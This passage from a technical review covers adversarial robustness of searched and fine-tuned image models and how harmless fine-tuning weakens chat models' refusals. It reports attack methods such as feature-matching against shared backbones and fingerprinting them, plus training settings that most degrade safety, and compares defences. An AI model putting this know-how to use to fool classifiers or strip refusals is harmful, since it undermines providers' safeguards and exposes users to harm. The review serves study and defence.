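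Networks that learn quickly tend to have a smooth loss and low gradient variance. If the loss is smooth, the gradient changes little from one point to the next, so a step along it has roughly the expected effect. If gradient variance is low, different images give similar gradients, and a small batch is enough to estimate the right direction. Before training, the searched networks had less than a hundredth of the gradient variance of the hand-designed ones. According to Pang and colleagues, the same properties help attackers. A smooth loss makes each step of projected gradient descent more reliable, and a black-box attacker can estimate the gradient with fewer queries.

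The researchers tested the structural part of this explanation by altering the DARTS cell. They made it deeper, replaced its skip connections with convolutions, or did both. A search could produce similar cells by taking, say, five training steps instead of one and by reducing the weight on skip connections. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10:

| Cell | Easiest target | Hardest target |
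|---|---|---|
| Original DARTS | 100.0% | 86.7% |
| Deeper | 88.3% | 72.7% |
| No skip connections | 93.0% | 75.0% |
| Deeper, no skip connections | 82.0% | 65.6% |

Even with both changes, the attack reached the easiest target for more than 80% of images. The changes also made the network less resistant to poisoned data. When some training images were given random labels, the altered networks lost more accuracy than the original, especially those with deeper cells. Pang and colleagues suggest that deeper cells are also harder to fit to the correctly labelled images. Even without the changes, their searched networks had done worse than hand-designed ones in this test, losing about four percentage points more accuracy when a fifth of the CIFAR-100 labels were randomised.

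An experiment by Devaguptapu and colleagues also suggests that the search itself reduces robustness. They trained four networks built from cells picked at random from the set that DARTS searches. These averaged 14.5 per cent accuracy under the ten-step attack, compared with 7.1 per cent for the cell that DARTS had selected, though results varied widely between runs. Combining several small random networks raised the average to 21.7 per cent but lowered ordinary accuracy by about three points. If random choice does better than the search, the search is probably selecting for something that makes networks easier to attack.

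### Problems with the smoothness explanation

It is less clear that this something is a smooth loss. Adversarial training makes networks more robust, and Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that it also makes their loss much less curved around each input. Penalising curvature directly made networks about as robust as adversarial training did. Eustratiadis et al. (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, plotted the loss for the nine top-ranked defences on one CIFAR-10 leaderboard and presented them as strong defences with smooth loss.

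These findings are compatible with those of Pang and colleagues if slope and curvature have different effects. For a small change δ to an input x, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δ·Hδ

where g is the gradient and H, the matrix of second derivatives, measures curvature. When curvature is low, the last term is small and the attacker can raise the loss by about ε‖g‖₁ at most. That is a lot if the slope is steep and very little if it is gentle. The score of a linear model has no curvature at all, yet Amazon's logistic regression was very easy to fool because its slope was steep. A smooth loss therefore helps an attacker find the worst direction, but how much damage a step in that direction does depends mainly on the slope.

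The results under one-step and ten-step attacks also fit poorly with the idea that searched networks have an especially smooth loss. If the gradient barely changed within the budget, one long step would do nearly as much damage as ten short ones. The DARTS network's accuracy was 58.5 per cent after the one-step attack and 7.1 per cent after the ten-step attack, a difference of 51 points, compared with 28 points for ResNet-18. This suggests that the DARTS network's loss curves more within the budget than ResNet-18's.

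Pang and colleagues plotted the loss around randomly chosen inputs along two random directions, and it looked flatter for searched networks. But random changes reveal little about adversarial ones, as the example of the mugs and bowls showed. They also claim to prove that smoothness with respect to a network's parameters implies smoothness with respect to its inputs, but the proof wrongly assumes that if the squares of n numbers add up to 1, their absolute values add up to at most 1/√n, when the total is at least 1.

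Smoothness over parameters and over inputs can change in opposite directions. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) reports that adversarial training makes the loss less smooth over the parameters. This may explain why *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries* (2019) unexpectedly found the smoothest loss in an ordinarily trained network.

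The effect of skip connections on robustness is also uncertain. Among the hand-designed networks that Devaguptapu and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10, DenseNet, which connects all its layers with skip connections, was the most robust, while VGG, a conventional stack of convolutions without them, was the least. Skip connections may reduce robustness mainly when they replace convolutions that the cell needs.

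### Searches that aim for robustness

A search can also take robustness into account, and *HERCULES* (2026) describes many of the ways researchers have tried to measure it with little computation. RobNet gives each candidate a few rounds of adversarial training and then attacks it. REASON instead uses a robustness score that does not depend on any particular attack, and RACL limits how fast a network's output can change with its input. AdvRush favours candidates with a smoother loss around their inputs, according to *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (2024), so it selects for the property that Pang and colleagues consider a weakness. Attackers can also use search, and *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022) used it to find architectures that contain a backdoor.

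To compare such methods fairly, researchers need to know how robust every candidate is. In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) attacked all 6,466 distinct networks in a small search space, where each cell has six edges and five possible operations on each edge. All the networks had ordinary training. Among 408 networks with the same number of parameters, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 across all attacks and budgets ranged from 21 to 40 per cent. Most of the best 20 placed one convolution after another, which is consistent with the benefit Pang and colleagues found in deeper cells.

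Searching for robust architectures improved robustness only modestly. Jung and colleagues ran a local search, which improves a cell by changing one part at a time, guided first by ordinary accuracy and then by accuracy under a one-step attack. Against a strong iterative attack with perturbations of only 1/255, the networks from the first search scored 18.7 per cent and those from the second scored 23.2 per cent, though the second group lost 0.8 points of ordinary accuracy. The best network in the set scored 54.0 per cent, so the one-step attack was a poor guide to finding it. They also found that measures based on slope and curvature ranked networks fairly well for small perturbations but not for larger ones.

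### Architecture and training compared

In *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained all 6,466 networks on three datasets, which took about 107,000 GPU hours. Researchers can use the two benchmarks together to vary architecture and training separately. On CIFAR-10, the best network after ordinary training had an accuracy of about 30 per cent, averaged over one-step and iterative attacks at 3/255 and 8/255. A different network was best after adversarial training, with an average of about 60 per cent on the same attacks.

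Once the networks had adversarial training, it made little difference which of the good architectures a search picked. These are average results on CIFAR-10, with the iterative attack at 8/255:

| Search method | Guided by | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust network in the set | – | 79.4% | 48.2% |
| Local search | Robust accuracy | 79.4% | 48.1% |
| Local search | Ordinary accuracy | 79.6% | 47.8% |
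| Random search | Ordinary accuracy | 77.9% | 47.0% |
| AdvRush | Smooth loss | 58.7% | 33.0% |
| DARTS | Validation loss | 33.2% | 21.3% |

Even random search, which took the best of 150 networks, came within about a point of the optimum. Bad architectures fell much further short. The best network with four of its six edges removed reached only 31.9 per cent. DARTS and AdvRush also chose poor architectures here, but their networks had low ordinary accuracy too, so the result is better explained by how these methods perform on a small set of cells than by any special weakness to attack.

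The share of robust accuracy due to architecture therefore depends on which networks are compared. In this benchmark, adversarial training roughly doubled the best available score. Good architectures differed from each other by about one point, but good and bad ones could differ by more than 15. The networks were small and convolutional, and the images were at most 32 pixels wide, so the proportions may differ for the larger networks that services use. The effects of architecture and adversarial training are also harder to separate in those larger networks. *VanillaBench* (2026) matched 184 leading robust models to ordinary networks to measure how much adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy, but only 90 had an exact counterpart with published results.

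The benchmarks also show when an accuracy report is useful for choosing an architecture. Wu and colleagues calculated rank correlations, where 1 means two measures put the networks in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Among adversarially trained networks, the correlation between ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy under the iterative attack at 8/255 was 0.985. Among ordinarily trained networks it was 0.32, perhaps partly because few of them withstand an attack of that size. A service that ranks candidates by ordinary accuracy would therefore choose well if it then used adversarial training, but with ordinary training its ranking would give the customer little idea of which network best resists an attack.

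## Image models fine-tuned from shared pretrained networks

Few customers have enough photographs to train a deep network from scratch. A service can instead copy a backbone, a large network already trained on a million or more images, and fine-tune the copy on the customer's photographs. Many popular backbones are public, so an attacker can often download the same one. If fine-tuning changed little of the backbone, the attacker knows most of the customer's model without ever accessing it.

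### Three degrees of freezing

An image classifier is a chain of layers. Early layers detect lines and edges, later layers combine these into more complex patterns, and the last layer turns the resulting numbers, called features, into a score for each class. To make a custom model, developers copy every layer except the last and add a new last layer with one output for each of the customer's classes. They then train the model on the customer's photographs, but usually freeze some of the copied layers so that training cannot change them.

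*With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) describes three approaches, which differ in how many of the copied layers developers freeze. In last-layer training, they freeze all the copied layers and train only the new one. In partial freezing, they also train some of the later copied layers. In full fine-tuning, they freeze nothing, and the copied layers only supply the starting values. Training more layers lets the model adapt better to an unfamiliar task but requires more photographs and computing time.

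The researchers tried all three training methods on four tasks. For faces, they started from VGG-Face, a network trained on 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 people, and fine-tuned it to recognise 65 others from 90 photographs each. For the other tasks, they fine-tuned networks trained on ImageNet to recognise 1,000 people by their irises, 43 kinds of traffic sign and 102 kinds of flower. Training only the last layer produced the most accurate models for faces (98.6 per cent) and irises (88.3 per cent). On traffic signs it reached only 62.5 per cent, while freezing 10 of the 16 layers reached 96.2 per cent. Full fine-tuning was best for flowers, at 95.6 per cent, but worst for faces, at 75.9 per cent.

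The amount of data also affects which training method is most accurate. With 50 photographs per person instead of 90, last-layer training still reached 97.7 per cent accuracy on faces, but freezing two fewer layers gave only 19.1 per cent. Microsoft suggests starting with 50 images per label for Custom Vision. A service that picks the most accurate method will therefore often freeze the most layers for the customers with the least data, and those models are the easiest to attack through the backbone.

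### How frozen layers pass on weaknesses

Let T(x) be the output of the last frozen layer for an image x, and let h be the function computed by the layers after it, so that the customer's model computes h(T(x)). Suppose a seller alters a photograph of a knife to produce an image x′ with T(x′) = T(t), where t is a photograph of a toy. Then h(T(x′)) = h(T(t)), so the model gives the altered photograph the same scores as the toy photograph. This holds whatever data the service used to train the later layers, because their only input is the output of the frozen ones.

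A small change rarely produces an exact match, so Wang and colleagues look for the closest one:

minimise ‖T(x′) − T(t)‖₂ over x′, subject to d(x′, s) < P

Here ‖·‖₂ is the Euclidean norm and P is the perturbation budget. The distance d is DSSIM, a measure of visible distortion that is 0 for identical images and at most 1. For each task, the researchers chose a budget small enough that they could not see the changes, such as 0.003 for faces. They ran the optimisation on their own copy of the backbone, without querying the customer's model. Each image took about two minutes on one graphics processor.

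An approximate match can be enough. After last-layer training, the score for each class is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Let u be the weights for "toy" and v the weights for "weapon", and suppose the toy photograph scores higher as a toy than as a weapon by a margin m. For the altered knife, this margin differs by

|(u − v)·(T(x′) − T(t))| ≤ ‖u − v‖₂ ‖T(x′) − T(t)‖₂

If m is 6 and ‖u − v‖₂ is 2, the model still scores "toy" above "weapon" whenever the feature mismatch is below 3. The seller does not know m or the weights, but a closer match always tightens the bound.

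For untargeted attacks, Wang and colleagues tried five target images from different classes and kept the closest match. The table shows their success rates over 1,000 attempts of each kind, against the most accurate model for each task.

| Task | Frozen layers | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.4% |
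| Flowers | None of 50 | 1.1% | 37.3% |

The tasks differ in more than freezing, so the table alone does not prove that freezing is the cause. Varying the layer that the attack tries to match gives better evidence. On traffic signs, the attack worked best at the tenth layer, the last frozen one. Earlier layers were harder to match with a small change, and fine-tuning had altered the later ones. The untargeted result for irises is weak evidence because that model was so sensitive to noise that the attack almost always succeeded, whichever layer it matched.

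### Finding out which backbone a model uses

There are few good public backbones, so an attacker can test each one. For each candidate, Wang and colleagues made an image that brings the backbone's features as close to zero as possible. If the guess is right and the service trained only the last layer, that layer's weighted sum of features is also close to zero, so the scores are mostly its constants. These constants are all about the same size, so the scores are nearly equal, whereas a normal photograph produces very uneven scores.

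The researchers measured this unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all values are equal. They built seven models from seven backbones and sent each model ten images per candidate backbone. The coefficient averaged at most 0.058 for the right backbone and at least 0.443 for a wrong one. The method even distinguished two releases of Google's InceptionV3.

An attacker needs the scores for all classes to do this, so an endpoint that returns only a label would block it. The method also failed on the traffic-sign and flower models, which had fewer frozen layers. When it fails, the attacker still learns that the target is probably hard to attack and can look for an easier one.

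### Models built from providers' tutorials

Wang and colleagues followed tutorials for Google Cloud ML, Microsoft's CNTK library and Facebook's PyTorch library to see what ordinary customers would end up with. Google's tutorial used last-layer training on InceptionV3 and offered no other setting. The resulting flower classifier was 89.3 per cent accurate. The researchers correctly identified its backbone, and their attack succeeded 96.5 per cent of the time with a budget of only 0.001. Microsoft's library used full fine-tuning by default but also offered last-layer training. When the researchers chose that option with a VGG16 backbone, their attack succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time with a budget of 0.003.

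The PyTorch tutorial builds a classifier for ants and bees. The attack succeeded 88.0 per cent of the time after last-layer training and 87.4 per cent after full fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that full fine-tuning made little difference because the training was too short and gentle to change the copied layers much. The task was also easier for the attacker than the 102-class flower task, because with two classes any error produces the target label.

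These are laboratory tests of recipes that providers published. The researchers trained the Google model on their own computer, and for ethical reasons they did not attack any customer's model.

### Defences and their cost in accuracy

Wang and colleagues tested two defences. The simpler one deletes random pixels from each incoming image, classifies it three times and takes a majority vote. It requires no retraining, so customers could add it in front of an endpoint themselves.

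The other defence unfreezes every layer and retrains the model so that its internal values move away from the backbone's. Writing S(x) for the new model's values at the layer where T(x) was measured, it solves

minimise the classification loss, subject to Σ ‖a ∘ (T(x) − S(x))‖₂ > D

The sum runs over the training images. The list a gives more weight to values that matter more to the next layer, ∘ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and D is the required distance. A larger D gives more protection but can reduce accuracy.

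| Task | Defence | Accuracy | Targeted attack | Untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | None | 98.6% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Faces | Deleting about 40% of pixels | 91.4% | 30.3% | 92.5% |
| Faces | Retraining | 95.7% | 30.9% | 91.5% |
| Irises | None | 88.3% | 95.9% | 100% |
| Irises | Deleting 2% of pixels | 51.9% | 55.5% | 100% |
| Irises | Retraining | 91.0% | 12.6% | 94.8% |

Retraining is the better of the two defences. It also hid which backbone the model used, but it took two hours for the face model instead of several minutes, and only whoever controls the training can do it. Neither defence does much against untargeted attacks, so a seller who only needs to avoid the label "weapon" would still succeed most of the time.

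Attackers can adapt to pixel deletion by including it when they generate adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues see no clear countermeasure to retraining, because attackers lack the customer's training data. That seems too confident, since Papernot and colleagues had already built a working surrogate model from queries and 100 digits they drew themselves. A third defense, combining models built on different backbones, remained untested. Providers could also start from an adversarially trained backbone, or use Renofeation, a fine-tuning method designed to keep the new model from inheriting the backbone's weaknesses.

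### Attacks that need only the backbone

The attack by Wang and colleagues needed a photograph of the target class. They also tried a standard attack on the backbone's own outputs, but fewer than 0.3 per cent of the resulting examples fooled the fine-tuned models. *Headless Horseman* (2020) reports much more success with a similar attack. The attacker did not know the customer's classes or their number, and used the last layer that came with the public network. With ε = 8/255, the attack raised the error rate of a CIFAR-10 classifier with a frozen backbone from 22.1 to 66.2 per cent. Random noise of the same size raised it to 44.4 per cent, so about half of the increase did not depend on the attack's design. The two results may differ because the standard attack looks for the smallest change that fools the backbone, and a change that small may not fool a model with a different last layer.

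Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, studied the problem on a much larger scale. They trained 352 models from 21 backbone families on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and datasets of pets and flowers. They used four tuning methods, training either the whole network or only the new layers, and adding either one new layer or three. They made about 20,000 comparisons of how well attacks transferred between models with the same backbone.

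Their simplest attack uses the backbone alone. It runs projected gradient descent to increase

1 − cos(B(x′), B(x))

where B(x) is the backbone's features for the original image and the cosine is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction. The gradient is zero at the original image, so the attack has to start from a random point nearby. According to Arakelyan and colleagues, it beat Square Attack and almost every surrogate they had fine-tuned, and came close to white-box attacks. On one backbone, it also did at least as well as surrogates trained with the target's exact recipe and data. An attacker who has the backbone may therefore gain little from learning how the customer tuned it.

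The paper presents the gaps between these attacks only in charts, and its comparison with Square Attack is weak because that attack had ten queries per image, while query attacks usually need 1,000 to 100,000 according to the paper. The average transfer rates for each backbone are also hard to interpret, because they include images that the target misclassified before any attack. The highest rates, about 90 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 99 per cent on CIFAR-100, are for backbones pretrained to predict colours. Random guessing among 10 and 100 classes would give the same error rates, so some of those models may have been nearly useless before any attack.

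Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, provide exact figures from a different task. They attacked detectors that classify images as real or AI-generated, each built on one of three frozen backbones, with ε = 8/255. These are the shares of correctly classified images that each attack turned into errors:

| Attack | CLIP | Swin | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone only, as in Arakelyan and colleagues | 50% | 51% | 28% |
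| Backbone plus one layer trained by the attacker | 83% | 84% | 49% |
| Backbone plus layers trained on images and text labels | 100% | 99% | 56% |
| White-box | 100% | 100% | 62% |

Here the backbone-only attack was about half as successful as the white-box attack. The bound given earlier suggests why. With two classes, only movement along one direction, u − v, changes the model's prediction, and an attack that just pushes the features far away may mostly push them in other directions. Attackers who know the task can find the right direction by training their own layer. With 10 or 100 classes there are many boundaries to cross, which may be why Arakelyan and colleagues found a smaller gap.

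In this comparison, the attackers trained their layers on the same images as the detector, which is the best case for them. But Musso and colleagues report that attack success rates often stayed close to white-box levels when the attackers used different data. The attack's limit of 14 steps may partly explain the relatively good figures for DINOv2.

Models that customers fine-tune from the same backbone can also be vulnerable to the same altered image, even if their tasks are unrelated. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, altered images to distort the features that public backbones extract from them, and found that these images disrupted several tasks. One image fooled both a classifier and a model that outlines objects, while images altered to attack a single task transferred poorly to others.

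### How far fine-tuning protects a model

The evidence on full fine-tuning is mixed. Arakelyan and colleagues found that it made surrogate attacks much less effective, and that whether the target was fully fine-tuned mattered more to the attacker than its dataset or the number of new layers. But they also report that their backbone-only attack worked well regardless of the tuning method, which is hard to reconcile with the low success rates on Wang and colleagues' flower model. The difference may depend partly on how far training moves the parameters, as the ants and bees results suggest.

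Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, found that fine-tuning has opposite effects on two kinds of attack. On small images of digits and objects, fine-tuned models resisted a white-box fast gradient sign attack better than models trained from scratch. To measure transfer fairly, the researchers compared accuracy under a transferred attack, a_b, with accuracy under the white-box attack, a_w:

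γ = (a_b − a_w) / a_w

A value of 0 means the transferred attack does as much damage as the white-box attack. Adversarial examples transferred better from a source model to its fine-tuned copy than between independently trained models. The gain in white-box robustness may be overstated, because a one-step attack also made the DARTS network look robust.

More recent work tries to make attacks survive fine-tuning. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) requires this and counts an attempt as successful only if it produces the intended label. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes that the defender fully controls fine-tuning, but customers of automatic services do not have that control.

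Even when attacks succeed often on average, an attacker cannot count on a particular image. A 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, cited by Arakelyan and colleagues, concluded that it is nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a given adversarial example will transfer to an unseen model. *TransferBench*, a benchmark for attacks that combine several surrogates, found that earlier evaluations had tested such attacks only under overly optimistic conditions. This unpredictability would deter a seller who loses an account after one failed attempt, but not one who can keep uploading new versions.

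### What services disclose about their backbones

In 2018, Google's tutorial identified the backbone and the frozen layers, and Microsoft and PyTorch offered short lists of backbones. Today, customers who pick a model from a catalogue still know which one they are using, but customers of automatic image services such as Custom Vision usually do not. It is unclear which backbones these services now use, whether those backbones are public, and how many layers the services freeze, so the success rates above may not apply to them.

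Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker who can't download a private backbone could still obtain it by becoming a customer. If Custom Vision, for example, freezes the same backbone for everyone, an attacker could train a model on any photographs, export it and extract the layers it shares with other customers' models.

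## Language models fine-tuned through a service

Customers who fine-tune a language model usually start from a chat model, which its developer has already trained to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, such as for help with fraud. Fine-tuned image models can inherit weaknesses from their backbones. Fine-tuning a chat model can also weaken its refusals, even if the training examples are harmless and the customer only wanted to change the model's style.

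### The example file, the settings and the provider's checks

Suppose the marketplace wants a chatbot to answer buyers' questions. Its staff prepare a file in which each line is an example containing a buyer's message and the answer the model should give. They can add a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a file needs at least ten examples, and 50 good ones are a sensible start.

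A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. For a request x and an example answer with tokens o₁ to oₙ, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log P(oₜ | x, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

Training lowers L by making each token of the example answer more probable, given the request and the tokens before it.

Instead of full fine-tuning, a service can use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to some of them. A weight matrix W with d rows and d columns becomes

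W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, the service trains 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* offers both methods, and describes LoRA as cheaper and full fine-tuning as potentially better.

Customers control few training settings. OpenAI lets them set the number of epochs (passes over the data), the batch size and a learning-rate multiplier. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists epochs, the size of the low-rank addition and the learning-rate multiplier as the settings for Gemini. Google Cloud's *Fine-tune Gemini using custom settings for advanced use cases* recommends leaving all three on automatic.

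Some providers also check the training data and the tuned model. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks for GPT-4 and GPT-4o models. The service rejects a training file with too much violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm content. After training, it simulates conversations with the model and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful. OpenAI tests tuned models in 13 categories of harm and blocks a model that fails too often in any category. Neither company's guide gives numerical thresholds, so customers whose model passes don't know how many harmful requests it will answer.

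OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026, it stopped access for organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and its remaining customers can start new jobs only until 6 January 2027. OpenAI says fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working eight days later. Customers who move to another provider, such as Google or Amazon, will have to fine-tune a different model and repeat their tests.

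### Attacks on text have no small-change budget

An adversarial input to a language model is text written to make the model break its rules or give a wrong label. Text has no equivalent of the small limit on how much an attacker may change an image, since changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. An attacker who wants harmful help doesn't have to preserve an original meaning and can send any text.

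Researchers therefore send the model a fixed list of harmful requests and report the share it answers harmfully, usually using another language model to judge the answers. The studies of refusal below did not disguise their requests. Attackers can choose their own wording, so they should get harmful answers at least as often.

### Harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals in 2023

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, which let them set only the number of epochs. They also fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model, on their own machines with its official recipe. The training data were Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which adds images.

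They trained for one epoch, then sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The table shows the share that scored 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
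| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The GPT-3.5 results are direct evidence about models that customers train on a platform. The damage was uneven, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were among the worst affected categories. A customer who tested the model with a few violent requests could have missed the damage.

### Newer models and the kind of training data

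Harmless fine-tuning can still weaken refusal in newer open models, but the effect depends heavily on the data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 harmless fine-tunes of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They counted refusal as weakened if the share of 288 harmful requests that a model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points after fine-tuning.

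Seven of the models were fine-tuned with LoRA separately on 1,600 examples from each of five datasets, with three random seeds per dataset. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 of its fine-tunes, Dolly in 18, and Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions, in 15. The median rises were 22, 22 and 15 points, respectively. Medical exam questions never weakened refusal, and school mathematics problems did so in only one model, by 23 to 35 points. A marketplace that trains a general assistant therefore runs a much higher risk of weakening refusal than one that trains a model for a narrow task.

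Full fine-tuning weakened safety more than LoRA did. On the three instruction datasets, Llama 3.1 complied with 34 to 59 per cent of harmful requests after LoRA and 54 to 84 per cent after full fine-tuning, compared with 0.7 per cent before fine-tuning.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) raised Llama 3.1's rate of harmful answers from 6.2 to 75.4 per cent by full fine-tuning on only 100 Alpaca examples. Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. With 256 additional safety examples, the model at first answered no harmful requests, but it answered 85.7 per cent of them after the same fine-tuning. With 10,000 additional safety examples, it still answered 59.6 per cent after fine-tuning.

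Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6 to 55.0 per cent, although Guo and colleagues describe the loss of other abilities as mild. With 5,000 examples, the score fell to 28.0 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A customer would probably notice that this model was broken and discard it. Fine-tuning with LoRA on 5,000 examples is more worrying, because the model still scored 65.3 per cent on MMLU but answered 44.8 per cent of harmful requests.

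Neither team tested the larger proprietary models that customers tune on Google's and Amazon's services.

### Why refusals are fragile

A common explanation is that safety training mainly shapes the first few tokens of an answer. *LookAhead Tuning* (2025) cites several studies that support this explanation. A model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so the opening of an answer, such as an apology or the first step of a plan, usually determines whether the rest refuses or helps.

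Fine-tuning may need to change a model only slightly to stop it refusing most harmful requests. In an invented example, a model opens its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 99 per cent of the time, so its log-odds of refusing are ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.6. If fine-tuning lowers the log-odds by 5, to −0.4, the model refuses only 40 per cent of the time. Training on a harmless dataset pushes in this direction because nearly every example answer begins by helping.

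The first words of an answer strongly affect whether it is harmful, but don't fully determine it. Guo and colleagues tested this by making fine-tuned models begin every answer with a fixed apology, without changing any weights. The rate of harmful answers fell from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the version of Llama with 10,000 extra safety examples, but only from 85.7 to 34.8 per cent in the version with 256.

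Qi and colleagues had suggested that models might simply forget their safety training. Cao and colleagues tested this by training a probe, a linear classifier that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests using the model's internal states. They trained it on each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They measured how well it separated the two kinds of request:

d′ = (mean score for harmful − mean score for harmless) / pooled standard deviation

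At the last token of the request, all 138 fine-tuned models kept 97 to 113 per cent of the original separation. The separation shrank by the end of the chat template, the fixed markers between the request and the answer, where the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38 per cent and the others 87 per cent. The information that a request is harmful is still present, but it has less influence by the time the answer begins. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can show what information a model's states contain, but not whether the model uses it.

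It is less clear which layers are responsible. Guo and colleagues blame the last few, partly because the model's outputs became more sensitive to changes in those layers' weights. They measured sensitivity as the largest average of (v·g)² over all unit vectors v, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal with respect to a layer's weights. In the final layer, this value rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. But it tends to grow whenever refusals become less likely, because the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This gradient is near zero when the model almost always refuses and larger when it seldom does. The increase may therefore be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause.

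They also copied the final layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9 per cent of the preference for refusing. That state directly determines the next token, so the copy was almost certain to work. Cao and colleagues found that models with weakened refusals began to differ from the others between 30 and 69 per cent of the way through the layers, which suggests that the change starts before the final layer. But most of their models had LoRA only on the attention layers, so the two studies may have observed different changes.

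The first-words explanation also does not easily account for why mathematics problems rarely weakened refusals, since their answers open with help too. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other explanations, including the similarity between the customer's data and the data used for safety training. Everyday instructions may weaken refusals more than mathematics problems do because they look more like harmful requests.

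### Learning rate, batch size and prompt template

When Qi and colleagues raised Llama-2's learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and reduced the batch size from 128 to 16–64, harmful answers generally became more common. Training for more epochs did not necessarily increase the harm. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) also found more harm at higher learning rates and suggests a lower rate as a simple safeguard. In that study, 50 to 100 examples did the most damage, although the researchers had picked harmless examples likely to weaken refusals.

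A customer can follow this advice only roughly, because they cannot tell the learning rate from a multiplier. The advice can also conflict with the usual guidance on performance. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* recommends a higher multiplier if the model does not seem to be learning. Stopping early offers limited protection, since Cao and colleagues found that compliance had already risen 9 points after 25 of 200 training steps, out of an eventual rise of 22 points.

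The effect of the prompt template is less clear. Qi and colleagues used each dataset's standard system prompt in both training and testing to isolate the effect of fine-tuning. GPT-3.5's starting rates of 5.5 and 4.5 per cent differ because of these prompts. The experiment does not show what happens when a customer trains with one prompt and deploys with another.

### Safeguards compared

Screening for harmful content can't help if the fine-tuning examples contain none. Customers could instead avoid examples whose gradients conflict with safety training, but Guo and colleagues found that this reduced the damage only partly. One of the two selection methods they tried increased the damage for the model with 10,000 extra safety examples.

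These are the shares of harmful answers after fine-tuning on Alpaca. The teams judged answers differently, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Safeguard | Model | Without | With | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing 100 low-conflict examples | Llama 3.1 | 76.2% | 52.7% or 66.7%, depending on method | Guo and colleagues |
| Mixing in 500 safety examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31.8% | 19.7% | Qi and colleagues |
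| LoRA, 100 examples | Llama 3.1 | 75.4% | 2.4% | Guo and colleagues |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | Llama 3.1 | 71.2% | 44.8% | Guo and colleagues |
| Training that favours flat regions of the loss (ASAM), 100 examples | Llama 3.1 | 75.4% | 63.3% | Guo and colleagues |

The safety examples in the second row pair harmful requests with refusals. They reversed less than half of the increase from 5.5 per cent, and doubling their number to 1,000 did not help further. *AsFT* (2025) reports that mixing also works only within a narrow range of learning rates. It presents a method that limits weight changes in directions harmful to safety and works over a wider range. A customer cannot add such a method to a service that runs its own training code, but can often choose LoRA. LoRA is the most effective of these safeguards for small datasets, though its protection weakens as the dataset grows.

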